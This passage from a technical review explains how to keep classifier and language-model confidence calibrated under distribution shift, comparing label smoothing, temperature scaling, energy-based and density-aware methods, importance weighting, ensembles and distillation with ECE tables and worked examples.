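| BERT | QQP → TwitterPPDB | 2.71 → 6.33 | 8.51 → 6.30 |
| BERT | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 2.49 → 10.01 | 12.62 → 5.73 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI → MNLI | 1.93 → 6.38 | 3.62 → 4.50 |
| RoBERTa | QQP → TwitterPPDB | 2.33 → 6.11 | 9.55 → 8.91 |
| RoBERTa | SWAG → HellaSWAG | 1.76 → 8.81 | 11.93 → 2.14 |

Label smoothing lowered ECE in five of the six shifted tests but raised it in all six original ones. A general reduction in confidence would produce much of this pattern. RoBERTa is right on 82% of SWAG questions, and smoothing should lower a calibrated model's average confidence there to about 75%, making it underconfident by 8 points. This is close to the measured ECE of 8.81%. On MNLI, the same calculation turns about 3.6 points of overconfidence into 3.7 points of underconfidence, which explains why ECE hardly changed. On HellaSWAG, however, it predicts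 that about 8 points of overconfidence would remain, but the measured ECE was only 2.14%. If accuracy stayed the same, smoothing had a benefit there beyond the general reduction in confidence.

Temperature scaling raised the ECE of all six smoothed models on the original data, for example from 8.81% to 11.40% for RoBERTa on SWAG. A temperature fitted in the usual way should correct these models' underconfidence, so Desai and Durrett may have fitted it to smoothed labels.

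Label smoothing helped less when Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other question sets. They also tested a method of their own, EUA-Cal. It saves a copy of the model from early in training, when ECE is lowest, and adds two penalties to the loss. One applies when the model's probabilities depart from the copy's. The other applies when they depart from probabilities based on how close the example's features in the copy are to the average for each class. ECE is in percent:

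| Training | ARC-Easy (original) | ARC-Challenge | SciQ | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.54 | 18.25 | 6.72 | 25.42 |
| Label smoothing | 3.83 | 18.69 | 4.98 | 21.82 |
| EUA-Cal | 1.67 | 9.25 | 2.50 | 12.48 |

Label smoothing lowers the target for every example equally, whereas the early copy's confidence varies between examples. This may be why EUA-Cal worked better both with and without a shift. But it reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 79.8% to 77.6%.

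In the image study by Roschewitz and colleagues, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave models trained from scratch the lowest ECE under shift on seven of eight tasks without recalibration. On Living17 and Entity30, the combination halved ECE compared with ordinary training. Neither method was reliable alone. After recalibration, no special loss was consistently better than the ordinary one, so these losses are mainly useful to developers who cannot recalibrate.

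### Adding unrelated images to the held-out data

Adding unrelated images to the data used to fit a temperature can also make the scaled predictions less confident. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a surface texture for every ten labelled held-out images. They gave each texture photograph a target probability of 1/K for each of the K classes, then fitted the temperature on the combined set. They used the same texture photographs for classifiers of animals, mammograms and tissue slides.

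The two-class model from the discussion of temperature scaling has logits that differ by 4 on the original data, where it is right 88% of the time and its best temperature is 2.0. If its logits differ by 3 on the unrelated images, adding one such image for every ten held-out images raises the fitted temperature to 2.2. On shifted data where the logits also differ by 3 and accuracy is 65%, this shrinks the confidence gap from +0.17 to +0.14, but it makes the model underconfident by 0.02 on the original data.

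The measured results show the same trade-off. On all eight tasks, the methods that used texture photographs gave the best calibration under shift, by both ECE and Brier score, regardless of the training loss or whether the task's own images resembled the textures. On five tasks, however, better calibration under shift tended to come with worse calibration on the original data, sometimes much worse. For fine-tuned pretrained models, temperature scaling with unrelated images gave the best average of original and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

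Energy-based calibration uses unrelated images to give each input its own temperature. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, start from the energy of the logits:

$$F(z) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Large logits give a low energy. The energy also contains information that softmax discards. For example, the logits 8, 7 and 6 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, but their energies are −8.4 and −2.4. The method fits one bell curve, $P_1$, to the energies of correctly classified held-out images and another, $P_2$, to those of misclassified and unrelated images. The temperature for a new input is

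$$T(z) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_1(F(z)) + \theta_2 P_2(F(z))$$

where $T_0$ is the ordinary fitted temperature, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are fitted by squared error. With positive values of both, an input whose energy is typical of mistakes gets a higher temperature and therefore a lower confidence.

Kim and Kwon found that their method often had a lower ECE on corrupted images than earlier methods, even without unrelated images. But when Roschewitz and colleagues gave the simpler methods the same unrelated images, temperature scaling did at least as well. They found no statistically significant differences among the methods that used these images. The benefit seems to come from the images rather than the energy formula.

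### Distance to the training data

Density-aware calibration lowers confidence on inputs that are unlike the training data. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, measure how far an input lies from its nearest training examples in several of the network's hidden layers. In a simple version of the idea, the temperature is

$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\, d_l(x)$$

where $d_l(x)$ is the distance in layer l and the weights are fitted on held-out data. This can correct an error that a single temperature cannot. In the earlier example of a model that gives sharp and blurred skin photographs the same logits, temperatures of about 1.3 and 3.3 would calibrate it on both, provided that blurred pictures lie farther from the training data. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies the idea to detecting objects in 3D, using an estimate of how typical an object's features are of the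 training data.

The method cannot help if the network represents unfamiliar inputs like familiar ones. Su and colleagues found this for unseen subtypes, whose features were slightly less unusual than those of seen subtypes. Roschewitz and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Density-aware calibration had little effect on Living17 and Entity30, where the shift consists of unseen subtypes. It helped substantially on mammograms from other scanners, but with some recalibration methods it made calibration worse on tissue slides from other hospitals.

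### Simulated shifts and adaptive blends

Another approach is to corrupt the held-out images before fitting the recalibration function. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (Tomani, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) reports that this substantially improves calibration under shift. But the amount of corruption is fixed in advance, so the correction can be too strong for a mild shift and too weak for a severe one.

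Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, adjust the strength of the correction using unlabelled data from the new setting. Their method, ACE, has three steps:

1. Fit one recalibration function on the ordinary held-out data.
2. Fit a second on a harder sample of the same data, with ten wrong answers for every right one.
3. Blend the two outputs, giving the first a weight equal to the model's average confidence on the new data divided by its average confidence on the held-out data.

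With temperature scaling, the blend is equivalent to a single temperature T:

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{w}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-w}{T_{\text{hard}}}$$

For example, if average confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the weight w is 0.75. Temperatures of 1.2 and 4 then combine to about 1.45.

Zou and colleagues compared both approaches on an ImageNet network with 152 layers, using spline calibration. The table gives ECE in percent. ImageNet-V2 has several versions that differ in how its makers selected the photographs:

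| Test set | Ordinary held-out data | Corrupted held-out data | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, standard version | 4.5 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-V2, easiest version | 1.3 | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 19.6 | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-R, renditions | 13.1 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 45.4 | 32.4 | 31.1 |

Corrupting the held-out images greatly improved calibration under strong shifts but worsened it under mild ones and on the original data. ACE avoided most of this harm, but it infers the severity of the shift from the fall in average confidence, which is often much smaller than the fall in accuracy. This may be why ECE was still 31% on ImageNet-A. If a model's confidence did not fall at all, ACE would make no additional correction.

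### Importance weighting

Unlabelled inputs from the new setting can also show which of the old labelled examples matter most. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the old and new inputs. Under covariate shift, the average of any loss ℓ on the new data equals a weighted average on the old data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{P}[w(X)\,\ell], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

An analyst can therefore fit a temperature for the new setting by minimising the weighted loss on old labelled data, as Pampari and Ermon proposed for covariate shift.

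In the earlier example of two clinics, the held-out data have two sharp pictures for every blurred one, and the new clinic has the reverse. Sharp pictures therefore get a weight of 0.5 and blurred ones a weight of 2. The weighted accuracy is 70%, which matches the model's actual accuracy at the new clinic.

The method requires overlap: p(x) must be above zero wherever q(x) is. If the held-out data contain no blurred pictures, no weights can show how accurate the model is on them. Weak overlap also causes problems, because a few examples then determine the result. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size:

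$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example above, with 3,000 held-out pictures, it is 2,000. If only 30 of those pictures were blurred and the new clinic had only blurred pictures, it would be 30.

In practice the densities are unknown, so analysts often train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If c(x) is the probability it gives that input x is new, and the two sets are equally large, the weight is c(x)/(1 − c(x)). This works poorly if the classifier can tell the two sets apart almost perfectly. In the blood-cell study by Sharma and Tapadiva, a simple classifier identified which collection a picture came from with 99.7% accuracy, so nearly all old pictures would have a weight close to zero.

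Under label shift, each class is instead weighted by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. Lipton and colleagues estimate the new frequencies from the model's predictions. Suppose a detector classifies 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones as ill. If it classifies 26% of new patients as ill, the new prevalence π satisfies 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.26, so π is 10%. The correction from Bayes' theorem described earlier then gives the new probabilities.

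*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) adapts a language model to unlabelled questions by updating about 0.01% to 0.02% of its parameters while it is in use, with P(True) as the training signal. In tests of four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on four kinds of question, ECE fell from 0.170 for stated confidence to 0.050 after the updates, compared with 0.161 for P(True) itself.

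### Labels from the new setting

With labelled examples from the new setting, an analyst can refit the temperature directly and needs no assumption about the kind of shift. The number of labels required depends on how precise the result has to be. In the two-class example, the old temperature leaves a confidence gap of +0.17 at an accuracy of 65%. Refitting sets the model's confidence to the share of right answers in the new sample, whose standard error is

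$$\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{n}}$$

This is about 0.10 with 25 labels, 0.05 with 100 and 0.02 with 400. Refitting on even a small random sample would therefore probably improve on the old temperature here. If the old gap were only 0.03, refitting on 100 labels could easily make calibration worse.

More flexible methods need more labels. Kumar and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, a histogram with B bins needs about B/ε² labels to reach a calibration error of ε, while fitting a simple function and then binning its output needs only about 1/ε² + B. With ten bins and a small ε, the histogram may need roughly ten times as many labels.

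Researchers can also use labels to retrain the output layer on top of a frozen encoder with a loss that targets calibration. *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features* tests this on 15 combinations of dataset and model. DINOv2 gained little beyond what temperature scaling achieved. Where CLIP improved, the gain came from directly penalizing the difference between confidence and accuracy.

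### Calibrating ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three models chosen at random from those they had trained. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single models, whichever recalibration method they used. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging worked better under shift than applying it to the average, though the reverse was usually true on the original data.

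A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence wherever the members disagree. Suppose three calibrated members are each right 85% of the time. Their ensemble might be right 88% of the time with an average confidence of 82%, which makes it underconfident by 6 points. If a shift lowers its accuracy by 18 points and its confidence by 10, it becomes overconfident by 2 points. Scaling the average before the shift would remove the initial underconfidence, so the same shift would leave the ensemble overconfident by 8 points.

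This would also explain why unrelated images often made ensembles worse calibrated: averaging already lowers confidence, so a second reduction can easily be too much. On shifted retinal scans, mammograms and tissue slides, temperature scaling with texture photographs often gave a higher ECE than ordinary temperature scaling, and the harm was greater on the original data.

Ensembles of fine-tuned pretrained models, with each member temperature-scaled, gave the best results overall. The members came from a pool of different encoders, so their predictions probably differ more from one another than in the ensembles of text encoders discussed earlier, whose members all started from the same weights.

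### Whether these repairs help small models catch up

In the image study, these methods narrow the calibration gap between fine-tuned pretrained models and models trained from scratch, but do not close it. Fine-tuned pretrained models were still better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch and recalibrated with an energy-based method. Ensembles of pretrained models were also much better calibrated than ensembles of models trained from scratch.

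Recalibrating each model separately on labels from the new setting could bring both kinds of model to a similar ECE. The more accurate model would still have the better Brier score.

A small model might gain more from distillation, which trains a small "student" to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023), in *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, measured ECE under shift for two image networks trained on CIFAR-100. Averaged over four types of corruption, ECE was 0.155 for the teacher, 0.205 for a student trained alone and 0.178 for a distilled student. Adding mixup, which trains the student on blends of images, lowered the distilled student's ECE to 0.053. Mixup may account for most of that gain. On uncorrupted CIFAR-100 images, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, found that mixup alone lowered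 a student's ECE from 0.142 to 0.048, and that also distilling from the best teacher lowered it to 0.020. Students also tended to inherit their teacher's overconfidence or underconfidence.

A student's calibration also depends on the form of the teacher's output. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), language models trained on a teacher's full probabilities were well calibrated, but those trained only on its top choice were not. *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation* (2020) trained a single network to reproduce both the average and the spread of predictions from an ensemble of ten networks. Its ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was comparable to the ensemble's. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the transfer of calibration is largely untested for small language models that act as agents.
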